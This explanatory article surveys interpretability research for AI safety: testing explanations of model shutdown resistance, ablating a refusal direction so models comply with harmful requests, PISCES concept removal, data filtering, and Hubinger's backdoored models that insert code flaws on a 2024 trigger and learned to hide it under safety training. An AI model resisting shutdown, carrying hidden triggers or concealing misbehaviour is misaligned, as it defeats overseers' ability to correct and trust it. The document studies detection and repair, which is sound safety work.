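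METR also wants investigators to examine how the agents came to have the motive, as a separate question from what the motive was, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. They would need training records as well as access to the finished model.

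Predicting what a model will do is a harder test of a proposed motive than explaining what it did. If researchers think a model resists shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, then adding a sentence saying that shutdown takes priority should end the resistance. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. Google DeepMind recommends looking for small changes like this and used one to test its explanation of shutdown resistance.

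Researchers can also make predictions from internal evidence without identifying a circuit. If a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that they could control refusals this way. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which activations measured before further training predicted how well aligned a model would be afterwards. In another study, internal features sometimes revealed emerging misalignment before behavioural tests did.

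### Repairing a model

For repairs, knowing more about the parts can help. PISCES, a method for removing a concept from a model, works in three steps:

1. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with the concept, such as a particular toxin.
2. They look for those features in the output weights of the model's neurons.
3. They rewrite the affected weights with the unwanted features reversed.

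If a layer had only two neurons and the toxin feature appeared in the output of just one, the method would edit only that one. Barez and colleagues report that PISCES reduces accuracy on the removed concept to nearly chance, preserves the model's general abilities, and is more specific than the methods tested against it. They also warn that certain prompts might still draw out some of the knowledge.

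Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text instead of trying to remove the knowledge from a trained model. O'Brien and colleagues did this with material about biological threats for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained resistant to learning the subject even after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text (a token is a word or part of one). Filtering required no knowledge of the models' internal parts. But it has to happen before training, so it can't fix a problem discovered in a finished model. A model with a search tool can also look up the missing material.

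Simpler repairs need even less understanding. Developers can tell a model in its instructions not to do something, and Barez and colleagues note that this often works better than changing its activations. But the instruction may become less effective in a long conversation, and the underlying ability remains. Whether a repair needs a detailed explanation therefore depends largely on whether the developer wants to discourage a behaviour or eliminate the ability behind it.

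### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the sparse networks described earlier, defends the ambitious programme in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not his team. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows much more of what the program is doing, and often reveals several wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. Gao thinks a similarly full view of a model would be especially valuable for working out whether it is scheming, because very different explanations can fit the same outward behaviour.

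He also worries that future systems will be unlike today's. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working. Without that knowledge, a fix can be fragile, like one found by changing a program's settings at random. This is a reasonable argument for understanding mechanisms, though the understanding would have to carry over to new systems.

Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. The original circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small used 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left out the neuron layers. In the sparse networks, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The sparse circuits still work when researchers replace everything outside them with its average activation over ordinary training text. Gao admits that comparing sparse networks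 with an ordinary one isn't quite fair. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, and that full understanding may be impossible.

Nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so one commenter on the post considers a weaker goal, being able to answer any one question given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer, which again requires all the detail. If Gao would accept answers that are only more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter sees little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one.

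The two programmes disagree less about what is worth doing than their names suggest. Google DeepMind wants people to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks, not to stop doing it. Gao wants stricter tests of whether a circuit is faithful. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both, argues that each gets something important right and misses something.

### Showing that something is absent

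Most of the successful uses so far involve finding something or changing it. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed for harder jobs, such as showing that a model lacks a capability or guaranteeing its behaviour on untested inputs.

A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows why testing behaviour isn't enough. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Suppose testers check 10,000 programs from randomly chosen 2023 prompts and find no security flaws. They can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts like these is below about 0.03%, but they have learned nothing about how the models behave on 2024 prompts. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and some of that training taught the models to hide it better.

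MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that linear probes could predict from a model's activations whether it was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Even here, detection needed only a high-level label and a direction in the activations. But a probe like this detects bad behaviour when it is under way. It doesn't remove the behaviour, and it can't show beforehand that a model has no other kind of trigger.

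To show that, researchers would have to examine everything in the model that could matter, or prove that the rest is harmless. Current tools are far from doing either. Suppose an autoencoder found 9% of the features in a real model, the same rate as in the artificial test, and deception depended on one feature that was as hard to find as the others. A search would then miss that feature about nine times in ten. A search of a replacement model could also miss a mechanism that exists only in the original. Compact proofs cover every possible input, but only for very small networks and simple tasks.

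Some kinds of certification require a less complete explanation. Amodei notes that the law requires an explanation for mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models from being used to make them. A rejected applicant may only need to know which facts led to the refusal and whether a higher income would have changed it. A lender could answer both questions truthfully without a complete account of the model, though it would have to test that its answers matched what the model did.

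Barez and colleagues recommend combining internal evidence with behavioural tests and other safeguards, because one can catch what another misses. They also want researchers to report how much of a model they examined. A developer could then report finding no deception circuit among the most influential 10% of components and connections, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model has none.
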